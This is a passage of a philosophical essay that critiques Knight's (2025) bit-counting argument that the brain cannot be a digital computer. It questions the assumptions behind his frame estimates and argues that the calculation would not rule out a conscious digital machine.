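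He does not offer any of this as a hypothesis about what language models really experience. He doubts that there is always a hidden fact to discover, and thinks people might one day describe such systems as conscious while leaving the passage of time out of the description.

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, starts from a count of perceptual frames and reaches a conclusion that seems much less favourable to digital minds. He defines a stimulus frame as the smallest unit of sensation that a person can consciously distinguish, across all the senses. He estimates that each frame takes about 200,000 bits to specify and that people can distinguish 15 frames a second. Over 100 years this gives:

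47.3 billion frames × 200,000 bits = 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits

He estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 connections each and 4.7 bits per connection, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Since a lifetime of frames would need 3.4 times as much, he concludes that the brain cannot be a classical digital computer.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Knight's figures for the individual senses add up to about 175,000 bits, and touch accounts for 150,000 of them. For vision and hearing, he starts from compressed recordings and then divides by ten to allow for the limits of perception, but he makes no such reduction for touch. If he did, the lifetime total would fall to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, below his figure for the brain's capacity. He also counts frames for 24 hours a day, although people spend about a third of their lives asleep.

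A more basic problem is the assumption that the brain must hold a lifetime of frames, when a state can depend on its whole history without preserving it. Knight points out that a sip of red wine is a different experience if the previous sip was white, because the change is surprising. He infers that specifying a conscious state takes all the information in every earlier frame, even if the person has forgotten them. But a lamp with a button that switches it between on and off stores only one bit, even though whether it is on now depends on every press since someone installed it.

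Knight's frames also measure the resolution of experience rather than divide it into units. He bases the rate of 15 a second on evidence that people can distinguish events 50 to 70 ms apart, and a continuous experience with the same limit would give the same count. His argument therefore doesn't show that experience comes in frames or depend on that being true.

Even if the calculation were sound, it would be no obstacle to a digital artificial subject. It compares a lifetime of experience with the capacity of a human brain, and a machine can have more storage than a brain. Knight's 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits are about 1.2 petabytes, which would fit on a few dozen large hard drives.
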